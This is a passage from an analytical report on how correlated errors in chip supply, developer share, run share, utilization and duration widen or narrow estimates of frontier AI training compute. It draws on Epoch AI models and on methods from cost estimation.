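|---|---|---|---|---|
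| All chips sold | 20 million | 11% higher | 8.7% | 3% lower |
| Operating, if the lag is one quarter | 16 million | 11% lower | 10.9% | 21% higher |
| Operating, if the lag is two quarters | 12 million | 33% lower | 14.5% | 61% higher |

Dean's supply figure is too low compared with chips sold and too high compared with operating chips. The share is off in the opposite direction each time, mostly because OpenAI's 1.74 million is the same in all three rows, so a smaller total gives a larger share.

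The correlation between OpenAI's share and chip supply matters when an analyst multiplies the published range for the share, 10% to 15%, by the range for operating chips, 12 to 16 million. Treating the two as independent gives results from 1.2 million chips (10% of 12 million) to 2.4 million (15% of 16 million). But the high share corresponds to the low supply, and every correct pairing gives about 1.74 million. The simplest solution is to use OpenAI's chip count directly.

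### The ceiling on shares

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the developer uses all of it. If a share is p today, the developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the world's by b, then after t years the share is

p × (a/b)^t

Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from a combined share of 20%, with fourfold annual growth for the two companies and threefold for the world. At those rates, their share would double in about two and a half years, pass 80% in five and reach 100% after 5.6. Reaching 100% is impossible in practice because other companies will still be using chips.

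The growth rates must therefore converge eventually, either because the two developers slow down or because the world's supply speeds up. Epoch AI calculates that keeping frontier compute growing fourfold a year after that would require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. As a developer nears the ceiling, its growth depends increasingly on world supply, so an error in the supply forecast carries over to the forecast for the developer.

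The ceiling also links developers' shares, because one developer can gain share only if others lose it. The link is weak when shares are small. In the Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for shares that add up to 100%, the correlation between two developers' shares is −0.11 if each has 10% and −0.67 if each has 40%.

Developers can also rent chips directly to each other. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of SpaceX's other data center in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, equal to 24% of its median estimate for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The deal didn't change the world's chip supply, but an analyst who missed it would overestimate SpaceXAI's compute and underestimate Anthropic's by the same amount.

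SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, to Google from October 2026. Deals like these make estimates for individual developers go out of date faster than estimates for the world. They matter most for an estimate of the world's largest training run, because they can change which developer has enough chips to do it.

### Fast growth and the deployment lag

If the stock of chips sold grows by a factor of G a year and the deployment lag is L years, then

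operational share = G^(−L)

If the chip stock triples every year, a one-quarter lag leaves 76% of the chips running (3^(−0.25)), and a two-quarter lag leaves 58%. At Dean's slower growth of 2.25 times a year, the shares would be 82% and 67%.

Faster growth raises the number of chips sold but lowers the share of them in operation. Suppose an analyst knows that customers have bought 10 million H100e so far and expects this stock to triple in a year, but it grows by a factor of 3.6. The number sold is then 36 million, 20% more than the expected 30 million. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the share in operation is 73% instead of 76%, so 26.1 million are running instead of 22.8 million, an increase of 15%. Measured in logarithms, the surprise in running chips is three quarters of the surprise in chips sold. With a two-quarter lag, it is half.

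The offset applies only to errors in the growth rate. If a wrong price makes the chip count 20% too low in every quarter, the growth rate and the operational share are still right, so the number of operating chips is also 20% too low. The negative correlation is therefore important to include in a forecast for 2027, but much less so in an estimate for a past date, where the main error is in the price.

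Over longer periods, installation problems can create a positive correlation between chip sales and installation. Customers may keep buying chips for a while when they can't install them, but Epoch AI argues that this eventually becomes too expensive, and sales then fall too. Strong sales today are therefore some evidence that installation has been going reasonably well.

### Larger fleets and the run share

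The few known runs suggest that the run share falls as fleets grow. It was at least 20% for GPT-4.5 but probably 15% or less for GPT-6 Astra, by which time OpenAI's fleet was at least eight times as large. This evidence comes from only two runs at one company, and both shares are estimates.

Dean also forecasts that the fraction of the leading company's fleet used for training will fall from 40% at Agent-1 to 20% at Agent-4, while the fleet grows from 1.6 million to 14.4 million H100e. The number of chips used for training therefore grows about 4.4-fold while the fleet grows almost ninefold. The fraction falls in this forecast because of research automation rather than fleet size. Dean expects AI systems to take over much of the research in 2027, which increases the compute needed for experiments from 5% of the total in 2025 to 35% by late 2027. He describes these percentages as a best guess,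 and they depend on the scenario's very rapid AI progress.

A more general reason is that a fleet can grow by adding sites, while a training run usually needs chips that are close together. Pilz and colleagues found that the fastest company-owned supercomputers became 2.7 times as fast each year, while OpenAI's whole fleet has been growing about fourfold a year. If each run had to fit on the fastest supercomputer and both rates continued, the largest share of the fleet that a run could use would fall by about a third every year.

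Pilz and colleagues expect that limits on electrical power may lead companies to spread runs over several locations, which would relax this constraint. Fleet size and run share are probably negatively correlated, but a developer that saved capacity for one very large run could be an exception.

### Growth and the length of a run

A developer that wants to finish training by a fixed date has a reason to wait, because later chips are better value, but waiting leaves less time to train. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long to wait given this tradeoff.

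Suppose a fixed budget buys chips with a total speed of H₀ at time 0, and that this speed grows continuously at rate g. A developer that buys its chips at time S and trains until the deadline T performs

H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

operations. Waiting a little longer increases speed by a fraction g per year of delay and reduces the remaining time by a fraction 1/(T − S) per year of delay. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

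g × (T − S) − 1 = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best length for the run is therefore 1/g, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the computing power a developer can buy triples every year, g is 1.10 and the best length is 11 months. If it quadruples, g is 1.39 and the best length is 8.7 months. After one year, fourfold growth gives 33% more computing power than threefold growth, but the best run is 21% shorter. The two changes nearly cancel, so the run uses only 6% more computation in total.

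This would be a strong offset between supply and duration if developers followed the rule and had to buy all their chips before starting. The result changes when they can add new chips during the run, as the scenarios that Sevilla and colleagues calculated show:

| What improves over time | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | no | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | no | 9.1 months |
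| Hardware and budgets | yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | no | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | no | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | yes | 10.2 months |

A growing budget is a reason to delay a training run only if the developer can't add chips once the run starts. Better algorithms are a reason to wait even if it can, because the developer may have to choose its training method at the start. In a later update, Epoch AI judged that developers can add chips during a run with some engineering effort, so it left budget growth out of its calculation. It assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which gives a best run length of 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

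Actual training runs have been getting longer while chip supply has grown. Epoch AI found that training time increased by a factor of 1.4 a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. This doesn't refute the formula, which is meant mainly as an upper limit. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

It is more doubtful that developers choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the idea on 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which is within most of the limits. But the average run used a chip model released two and a half years earlier. If developers were trading time against hardware, longer runs would have used worse-value chips than shorter runs in the same year, but this happened only in 2016, which had four runs. New chips also arrive every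 one to two years, so a delay of a few months usually doesn't bring a better one. The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers chose the length of past runs.

In a reply to the post, a researcher at Epoch AI defended the upper limit of roughly a year but agreed that other considerations matter. He thinks developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. An unexpected increase in chip supply could then leave the length of runs unchanged, or shorten them because competitors would also be moving faster. The formula gives a plausible sign for the correlation, but the data don't support using the formula to set the correlation's size.

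Run share and duration are more directly connected. At the same utilization, a developer can do the same training with 100,000 chips in four months or 200,000 in two. Epoch AI suggests that developers who reach the limit on duration could use more chips. Renting makes this easier. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who can rent freely should wait and train briefly on many chips just before the deadline, though this works only if the run needs a small part of the available capacity. A larger run share should therefore tend to go with a shorter run. Nobody has published a measurement of how strong this tendency is among the largest runs.

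### Utilization

High utilization should be harder to achieve on larger clusters, because chips spend more time communicating and hardware fails more often. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips stops once a day and loses an hour, or 4% of its time. If chips fail at the same rate in a run on 100,000 chips, it would stop ten times a day and lose 42% of its time, unless the developer found a way to recover faster.

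Developers do find ways to recover from failures faster. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT, on 128 servers, failures interrupted training at least every day or two, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s and still reached a utilization of about 40%. Epoch AI found that utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year while the number of chips per run was also rising. That estimate uses only 22 models, and its 90% interval includes the possibility of no change.

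These figures mix the effect of cluster size with the effects of better software and changes in model design, so they don't show what would happen if one developer trained the same model on twice as many chips. Public data on utilization at different cluster sizes would help, but the best-documented recent measurements come from models with different designs. It is reasonable to assume either a small negative correlation between run share and utilization or no correlation.

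The link between utilization and duration is clearer. If a developer has chosen the model size and the amount of data, the training compute is fixed. A run planned for 120 days at 30% utilization then takes 150 days at 24%. The correlation is negative because the developer keeps training until it has processed the data. If it stops on a fixed date instead, low utilization reduces the training compute and the duration doesn't change.

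Interruptions have the same effect on the estimate. If the 120-day run also pauses for two weeks, it takes 134 days from start to finish, and its average utilization over that period falls from 30% to 27%. The product of duration and utilization stays the same, but an analyst who knows only the start and end dates and assumes 30% utilization will overestimate the training compute by 12%.

### Shocks that affect several companies

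The overheating of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which delayed installations in early 2025, is the best-documented common shock. An analyst who assumed a normal lag would have overestimated the operating fleet of every company waiting for the racks.

The delays probably raised DeepMind's share of operating chips relative to developers that depended on Nvidia, because Google's TPUs don't use Nvidia's racks. Any developer that had planned to train on GB200s had to wait or use older chips, which would change when the run started or how fast it went. One engineering problem could therefore affect the operational share, the developer share and the timing of training runs together.

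Unlike a count based on Nvidia's sales, a count of OpenAI's chips based on its disclosed power already includes most of the effect of any delay, because that power covers the capacity OpenAI actually had. The problem had probably faded by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI knows of no comparable trouble with the later GB300.

### The evidence for each link

The strength in the last column refers to the evidence for the sign, not the size of the correlation.

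| Errors in | Likely sign | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies' chip counts | positive | shared chip prices, power figures and deployment lag | strong |
| World supply and a share calculated by dividing by it | negative | arithmetic | strong |
| Supply growth and operational share | negative in forecasts | arithmetic of the lag | strong for growth errors, absent for price errors |
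| World supply and the leader's true share | unclear | demand can raise both, new supply can spread to more developers; one forecast to compare | weak |
| Two developers' shares | negative | shares sum to at most 100%; the Colossus 1 rental | strong, but the effect is small while shares are small |
| Fleet size and run share | negative | two OpenAI runs; clusters growing more slowly than OpenAI's fleet | moderate |
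| Supply growth and duration | negative in theory | the 1/g formula, which past runs don't follow | weak |
| Run share and duration | negative | more chips can replace time | moderate, no direct measurement |
| Run share and utilization | slightly negative or zero | more failures in large clusters; 22 models with a slight upward trend over time | weak |
| Utilization and duration | negative | slow runs take longer to process the same data | moderate, absent if the end date is fixed |

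## How much do correlations widen or narrow the result?

The sign of a correlation determines whether it widens or narrows the result. The size of the effect also depends on how uncertain the two factors are. For two factors with error factors k₁ and k₂, and a correlation ρ between their logarithms, the log-sum rule gains one term:

(ln k)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + 2ρ × ln k₁ × ln k₂

The new term comes from the *covariance*, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The term increases the total when the errors tend to go in the same direction and reduces it when they tend to cancel. With perfect correlation, the right side becomes (ln k₁ + ln k₂)², so the error factors multiply.

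Two factors that each have an error factor of 2 give these results:

| Correlation | Combined error factor |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 4.0 |

If the correlation between two equally uncertain factors is −0.5, their product is as uncertain as either factor alone. At −1, the errors cancel completely, as they do when an analyst multiplies a chip total by a share calculated from the same total.

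With more than two factors, the formula has one covariance term for every pair. Five factors make ten pairs.

### The five-factor example again

The earlier example had error factors of 1.3 for chips in operation, 1.6 for the developer share, 2 for the run share, 1.3 for utilization and 1.5 for duration. The median is 1.0e27 FLOP in every row below.

| Assumed correlation | Error factor | 90% interval, FLOP | Mean, FLOP |
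|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 3.7e26 to 2.7e27 | 1.2e27 |
| 0.3 between every pair | 4.1 | 2.4e26 to 4.1e27 | 1.4e27 |
| Perfect between every pair | 8.1 | 1.2e26 to 8.1e27 | 2.2e27 |
| 0.5 between chips in operation and developer share only | 2.9 | 3.4e26 to 2.9e27 | 1.2e27 |
| −0.5 between developer share and run share only | 2.3 | 4.4e26 to 2.3e27 | 1.1e27 |

A correlation of 0.3 is too weak to notice in a small data set, but ten pairs of factors correlated at 0.3 double the squared error of the result. A single pair correlated at 0.5 has much less effect, especially when one of the two factors is already well known. For example, the number of operating chips is uncertain by only a factor of 1.3 either way, so its correlation with another factor can't add much to the error.

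Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb for when risk assessors can safely ignore a correlation between normal or lognormal inputs. For the chain, the covariance term gives one such rule, which is that a correlation matters in proportion to the product of the two inputs' log standard deviations. The last column of the next table gives the correlation that would raise the combined error factor from 2.7 to 3.0 if every other pair were independent.

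| Pair | Error factor at −0.5 | Error factor at 0.5 | Correlation needed to reach 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer share and run share | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Run share and duration | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0.36 |
| Developer share and duration | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Run share and utilization | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| Chips in operation and developer share | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.83 |
| Utilization and duration | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
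| Chips in operation and utilization | 2.6 | 2.8 | impossible |

An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on how the run share correlates with the developer share and with duration. The correlation between chip supply and utilization hardly matters, since even a perfect one would leave the error factor below 3.0.

The available evidence suggests that several pairs are negatively correlated. Suppose the correlation is −0.3 between the run share and each of chips in operation, the developer share and duration, and also between utilization and duration, with all other pairs independent. The combined error factor is then 2.0. Nobody has measured these correlations, so the values are only illustrative, but they give a much narrower interval than a correlation of 0.3 between every pair.

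If five factors all have the same correlation with one another, that correlation can be as high as 1 but no lower than −0.25, because five errors can't all move opposite to one another.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

Dean's forecast for Agent-1 was about 4e27 FLOP. Suppose that figure is a median and the factors have the same uncertainties as in the example. The chance that the run exceeds 1e28 FLOP is about 7% if the errors are independent, 14% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, and 24% if all the errors are perfectly correlated. At 5e27 FLOP, which is closer to the median, the chances are 36%, 40% and 43%.

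For thresholds below the median, positive correlation lowers the chance of a crossing. The chance of exceeding 2e27 FLOP falls from 87% with independent errors to 79% with correlations of 0.3 and 71% with perfect correlation. Positive correlation makes both very large and very small runs more likely, so it can't serve as a safety margin that always raises the estimated chance of a crossing. It has the largest relative effect on thresholds far from the median. In the original example, with a median of 1.0e27 FLOP, correlations of 0.3 raise the chance of exceeding 5e27 FLOP from 0.4% to 3%.

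Positive correlation leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean. For a median of 4e27 FLOP, the mean is 4.8e27 with independent errors, 5.8e27 with correlations of 0.3 and 9.0e27 with perfect correlation. So multiplying the means of positively correlated factors gives too low a mean for their product.

Correlation between the parts of a sum, such as the costs that make up a project's total, doesn't change the mean of the sum and usually has little effect on the median. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives an example from aircraft production in *Correlation between Cost Elements*. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related costs moved the median only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. That increase is less than 1% of the total, so even a strong correlation can change the final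 figure by only a small percentage.

### DeepMind's chips

Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind's chips, 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, assumes that errors in the estimates of Google's operating fleet and of DeepMind's share of it are independent.

The two errors could be positively or negatively correlated. If Google has more chips than Epoch AI estimates because it invested more heavily in frontier AI, DeepMind's share is probably higher too. If the extra chips serve outside cloud customers, DeepMind's share is lower. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the interval to about 0.90 to 2.77 million H100e, and a correlation of −0.5 would narrow it to about 1.13 to 2.20 million.

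The published interval already reflects the correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's shares of Google's cloud and internal chips. By an approximate calculation, drawing the two shares independently would have narrowed the interval for DeepMind's overall share from 32%–67% to about 34%–63% and reduced the error factor for its chips from 1.59 to 1.51.

### Totals and comparisons

Correlation between different companies' chip counts affects the interval for an estimate that combines several companies, but not the interval for any one company.

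The five developers that Epoch AI covers used about 6.2 million H100e in total at the end of 2025. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total has a 90% interval of about 5.2 to 7.5 million. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to about 4.7 to 8.3 million. The error factor rises from 1.20 to 1.34 because shared errors don't cancel in the sum.

Positively correlated errors make comparisons between companies more certain. Dividing one estimate by another reverses the sign of the covariance term, so an error common to both cancels. The ratio of OpenAI's chips to DeepMind's has an error factor of about 1.7 if the errors are independent and 1.5 if their correlation is 0.5. An analyst may therefore be more confident about which developer has more chips than the separate intervals suggest.

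### A model with one common cause

Choosing ten compatible correlations one by one is difficult. A simpler method is to name a common cause and decide how strongly it affects each factor. Suppose D is the surprise in demand for AI, measured in standard deviations, so D = 1 means that demand is one standard deviation higher than expected. The error in factor i, also in standard deviations of its logarithm, is

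xᵢ = aᵢD + √(1 − aᵢ²) × eᵢ

Here eᵢ is an independent error that belongs only to factor i, and aᵢ is the factor's *loading*, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely it follows demand. The square root keeps the factor's total uncertainty unchanged. Since D is the only thing two factors have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

ρᵢⱼ = aᵢ × aⱼ

Suppose high demand increases the supply of chips and the leader's share of them, but the leader then has to use more of its chips to serve customers. With illustrative loadings, a surprise of one standard deviation has these effects:

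| Factor | Loading | Effect of D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in operation | 0.5 | 8% higher |
| Developer share | 0.6 | 19% higher |
| Run share | −0.5 | 19% lower |
| Utilization | 0 | none |
| Duration | 0 | none |
| Training compute | – | 4% higher |

These loadings produce a correlation of 0.30 between chips and developer share, −0.25 between chips and run share, and −0.30 between developer share and run share. Together, these correlations reduce the combined error factor from 2.7 to 2.4. Demand has a large effect on the size of the fleet but almost none on the size of the training run.

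If investors respond to high demand by financing larger training runs, the run share could rise instead. Changing its loading from −0.5 to 0.5 makes the run 59% larger when D = 1 and raises the combined error factor to 3.2. The effect of correlation therefore depends on whether an unexpectedly successful developer uses its extra chips mainly for customers or for training.

Weak correlations between every pair of factors have a large effect because the separate errors partly cancel in the product, while the shared error from demand does not. In the model, a loading of 0.55 on all five factors gives a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. Demand then accounts for 30% of the squared error in each factor but 65% of the squared error in the product. If the analyst learned the exact level of demand, the error factor would fall from 4.1 to 2.3.

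Cost estimators use a similar method. GAO describes assigning one risk to several parts of a project, so that if the risk occurs in a simulation, it affects all of them. The analyst then doesn't have to guess each pairwise correlation. The analyst still has to judge the loadings, but discussing how demand affects the run share is easier than choosing a correlation between two errors.

### Errors that persist from year to year

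Growth forecasts multiply one year's growth by the next, so the covariance formula applies to years as well as factors. Kumar and Manning forecast that the computing power used for AI will grow 4.1-fold a year, and add random noise to that figure with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise is 12% of the growth figure, or a log standard deviation of about 0.122.

If the yearly errors are independent, the log standard deviation after four years is 0.122 × √4, or 0.244, and the error factor is about 1.5. If the same error persists every year, the log standard deviation is 0.122 × 4, or 0.488, and the error factor is about 2.2.

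In an intermediate case, where the correlation between errors in successive years is 0.5 and halves with each further year between them, the error factor is about 1.8. The two extremes give the same result for a one-year forecast, but the difference between them grows with the length of the forecast, because an error that persists for t years produces a log standard deviation √t times as large as independent yearly errors would.

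The main text of Kumar and Manning's paper doesn't specify whether the simulation draws the noise once or every year. A single draw would be better, because their two sources differ on the long-run trend, which is 3.4 in Dean's forecast and 6.3 in the historical data.

A single draw would still not cover this disagreement. The historical rate is 4.4 standard deviations above 4.1, so the simulation would almost never produce it, even though Kumar and Manning gave it a quarter of the weight in their average. After four years, growth of 6.3 times a year gives a total about twelve times as large as growth of 3.4 times a year. In this forecast, the standard deviation of the noise therefore matters at least as much as its persistence.

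### Lessons from other fields

Engineers who estimate the cost of large government projects have worked on this problem for decades. They divide a project into parts, estimate each part's cost and uncertainty, and add up the estimates. The errors are seldom independent. Stephen Book, a cost analyst who worked on space systems, gives examples in *Critical Cost Issues for Ground Systems* (2004). Solving a technical problem in a radar can add weight, which raises the cost of the power supply and the platform that carries it. A delay in one part also raises the cost of others, because their staff must be paid while they wait.

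For n parts that each have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with every other part, Book gives the variance of the total cost as

nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

An analyst who ignores the correlation leaves out everything in the square brackets after the 1. The resulting error grows with the number of parts. If the true correlation is 0.2, this is how far the standard deviation falls short:

| Number of parts | Underestimate of the standard deviation |
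|---|---|
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 62% |
| 100 | 78% |

The formula also applies to the logarithms of equally uncertain factors in a product. A five-factor chain is therefore much less sensitive to a missing correlation than a cost estimate with a hundred parts. Splitting each factor into many smaller ones increases that sensitivity, and treating all the pieces as independent would narrow the interval without any new evidence.

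Cost estimators often use a default correlation when they lack data. *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis* (Smart, 2014) traces a common default of 0.2 to Book, who chose it because ignoring correlation underestimates the standard deviation by an amount that grows quickly until the true correlation reaches about 0.2, then more slowly. This default can still be far too low. If the true correlation in a 100-part project were 0.6, assuming 0.2 would make the estimated standard deviation about 40% too small.

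Smart tried to find a better default by assuming that the true correlation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and minimizing the average error. For large projects, the result is 0.25 if he measures the error as a percentage of the true standard deviation, but 0.63 if he measures it as a percentage of the estimated one. Minimizing the error in ordinary units gives 0.5. The analyst still has to decide whether overestimating the spread is worse than underestimating it. GAO reports that a handbook for US defense and space projects recommends 0.3.

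Using cost estimation's default correlation of 0.3 for every pair in the chain would give the error factor of 4.1. Smart assumes that correlations between costs are positive on average, which is reasonable when delays and design problems make many parts of a project more expensive at once. But several correlations in the chain are probably negative, so 0.3 is a poor central assumption for a training run, though it's useful for testing how wide the interval could become.

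Harris (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, reports that cost analysts still often ignore correlation. He proposes using a single correlation value for a whole estimate to save time, though this saves less time in a chain with only ten pairs to correlate.

*Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg, 1995) found that the choice of input distributions probably affects the result more than including or leaving out correlations. The run share supports part of this argument, because switching its distribution from lognormal to normal raises its median, whereas correlation alone wouldn't change the median of the product in the lognormal model.

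Raising the run share's error factor from 2 to 3 would increase the combined error factor from 2.7 to 3.7, which widens the interval about as much as adding a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of inputs. An analyst who is unsure whether the run share is known to within a factor of 2 or 3 should settle that before adjusting the correlations.

### Limits that hold for any dependence

A correlation doesn't fully describe how two quantities are related. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with two whole numbers that are each equally likely to take any value from 1 to 25. If the numbers are independent, their sum has a 12.5% chance of being below 14. If we know only that their correlation is zero, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to about 40%, because many different pairings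 of high and low values have no overall upward or downward trend.

Ferson and colleagues advise against assuming independence without evidence. When the dependence is unknown, they calculate the widest range of results that any dependence could produce.

A simpler approach they describe, *dispersive Monte Carlo*, doesn't go quite that far. The analyst draws a single percentile and uses it for every factor that multiplies, so those factors are all high or low together. Factors that divide get the opposite percentile. In one example with four inputs, this raised the standard deviation of the result from 2.4 to 7.7. For the five-factor chain, it gives the perfectly correlated interval, with an error factor of 8.1. Instead of perfect correlation, an analyst can also use the largest correlation that seems plausible for each pair of factors.

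Ferson and colleagues warn that the 95th percentile under perfect correlation is not the worst case, even though perfect correlation produces the largest variance. For example, if two lognormal factors each have a median of 1 and an error factor of 2, the 95th percentile of their product is 4 under perfect correlation, but another form of dependence can raise it to 5.2.

This limit holds because the product can exceed 5.2 only if at least one of the two factors exceeds 2.28, the square root of 5.2. Each factor has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 2.28, so the chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of the two chances, 5%. The product therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5.2, however the factors depend on each other.

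The product reaches the limit if both factors are in their top 5% at the same time but in opposite order, so that the highest value of one goes with a value of the other just above its 95th percentile. This spreads out the extreme values, so all of the top 5% of products are above 5.2. With perfect correlation, the highest values combine with each other, which makes the largest products even larger, but only 2.5% of all products are above 5.2.

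Without any assumption about dependence, even the median could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.8 in the same example. It stays at 1 in the lognormal model, whatever the correlation, only because that model assumes a particular, symmetrical form of dependence.

For the five-factor chain, the 95th percentile can be no more than 14 times the lognormal model's median, or about 1.4e28 FLOP, however the factors are correlated. This is because the 95th percentile of the logarithm can't be higher than the average of its top 5%, and that average is largest when all five factors are at their highest together. By the same argument, the 5th percentile can't be below about 7e25 FLOP. Perfect correlation gives a 95th percentile of 8.1e27 FLOP and a 5th percentile of 1.2e26 FLOP.

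A range from 7e25 to 1.4e28 FLOP is too wide to serve as an estimate of a training run, and the dependence that would produce it is far-fetched. The range can still answer some questions, such as whether the run exceeds the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Its lower end is seven times that threshold, so if the intervals for the separate factors are right, the chance that the run is below the threshold is under 5%, however the factors depend on one another.

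Analysts can also relax the independence assumption for only some pairs. Ferson and colleagues illustrate this with a tank that can burst if its pump fails to stop. Treating all the component failures as independent gives a probability of bursting of 3.5 in 100,000 each time the tank is used. With no assumptions about dependence, it could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000. When they made specific assumptions about most of the components and left only one relation open, the range shrank to 3.499 to 3.504 in 100,000. In the chain, the relation between developer share and run share is the one most worth leaving open, because both are uncertain and the evidence about how they move together is limited.

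## Are published intervals too narrow?

A set of 90% intervals is too narrow if the true values fall outside them more than one time in ten. Nobody can count the misses for training runs, because developers seldom publish the true values. An analyst can still examine a forecast's assumptions about dependence, check whether two methods give the same answer, and compare old forecasts with what happened.

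Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that "some guesswork" goes into the uncertainty of its inputs. In its documentation, it calls the results credible intervals, which are ranges that express what an analyst believes. Such an interval can accurately reflect the analyst's beliefs and still be too narrow if the analyst overrates the evidence for an input or overlooks a correlation between two inputs.

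### What the published models assume

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 consists almost entirely of single numbers. His growth rates for world supply and the leading company's share multiply to about a 40-fold increase in that company's compute over the three years to December 2027. A few figures are ranges, such as a share of 15% to 20% at the end of 2027, but that range covers the two or three largest companies and doesn't express uncertainty about any one of them.

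The interval around the 40-fold estimate depends on the correlation between errors in the growth rates of chip supply and the leader's share. Suppose each growth rate has an error factor of 1.2 a year and the errors persist for all three years. The 90% interval then runs from 18 to 87 times if the errors are independent, from 16 to 103 if their correlation is 0.5, and from 23 to 69 if it is −0.5. The evidence on how supply and the leader's share move together is too weak to rule out any of these correlations.

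Epoch AI's models of individual developers include explicit choices about dependence. The last column of the table gives approximate results recalculated with a different correlation.

| Result | Linked inputs | Correlation used | Error factor | Error factor with another correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns, end of 2025 | Nvidia chips and TPUs | 0 | 1.17 | 1.20 at 0.5, 1.14 at −0.5 |
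| Chips Meta owns, end of 2025 | Nvidia chips and AMD chips | 0 | 1.23 | 1.27 at 0.5, 1.20 at −0.5 |
| DeepMind's chips, end of 2025 | its shares of Google's cloud and internal chips | 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.51 at 0 |
| Anthropic's chips, end of 2024 | cloud spending in 2024 and in 2025 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.42 at 0 |

Epoch AI simplifies by using independent draws for Google and Meta, but this makes little difference. A correlation of 0.5 between Google's Nvidia chips and its TPUs would raise the error factor for DeepMind's chips only from 1.59 to 1.61, because most of that error comes from uncertainty about DeepMind's share of the fleet.

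The correlation between DeepMind's two shares matters more. DeepMind's overall share is roughly the average of the two. When two equally uncertain quantities have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is √(1 + ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.22, so the interval for DeepMind's overall share is about a fifth wider than it would be with independent draws.

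A correlation of 0.5 between the size of Google's operating fleet and DeepMind's share of it would affect the published interval more than any change in the table, so an analyst testing the interval should start with those two quantities.

### Scenarios that move several inputs together

In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI combines random draws with three hand-built scenarios. It draws the price-performance of hardware, the length of the largest run and the distribution of compute across models at random, which gives an 80% interval within each scenario. It sets the other three inputs by hand:

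| Input or result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest training cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with more than 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

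All three inputs are low in the conservative scenario and high in the aggressive one, which amounts to assuming that they always move together. Epoch AI calls the scenarios plausible extremes and gives them no probabilities. Suppose each input had a 10% chance of being as low as its conservative value. All three would be that low in 10% of cases if they always moved together, but in only 0.1% if they were independent.

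The range of 10 to 80 models has an error factor of 2.8. If the three inputs were independent and had equal influence, the rule for combining error factors would reduce it to 1.8, for a range of about 16 to 52 models. But in Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, the number of models near the largest run has the most influence in the early years. If that input accounted for 60% of the logarithmic range and the other two for 20% each, the error factor would be about 2.0.

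The inputs may not move together. If investment in the largest cluster stalled, competitors would have time to catch up, so more models should be near the frontier. The conservative scenario instead combines stalled investment with only three models near the frontier. Epoch AI concedes in a note that this combination "isn't necessarily likely" and says it chose the combination because it gives the lowest counts.

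At the other extreme, the aggressive scenario requires electricity for 56 very large runs in one year. Epoch AI calculated that training them all would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while projections for all of the world's AI centered on about 100 gigawatts. It had already cut the cost of the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion because an earlier version of the scenario needed even more power. It considers the revised scenario possible but unlikely. A limit on total power works like a negative correlation, because larger runs leave less power for other runs of similar size.

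Epoch AI also leaves out some links between investment and the randomly drawn inputs. It suggests, for example, that high investment might speed up hardware improvement, and that faster improvement might shorten training runs. The first effect would widen the range and the second would narrow it.

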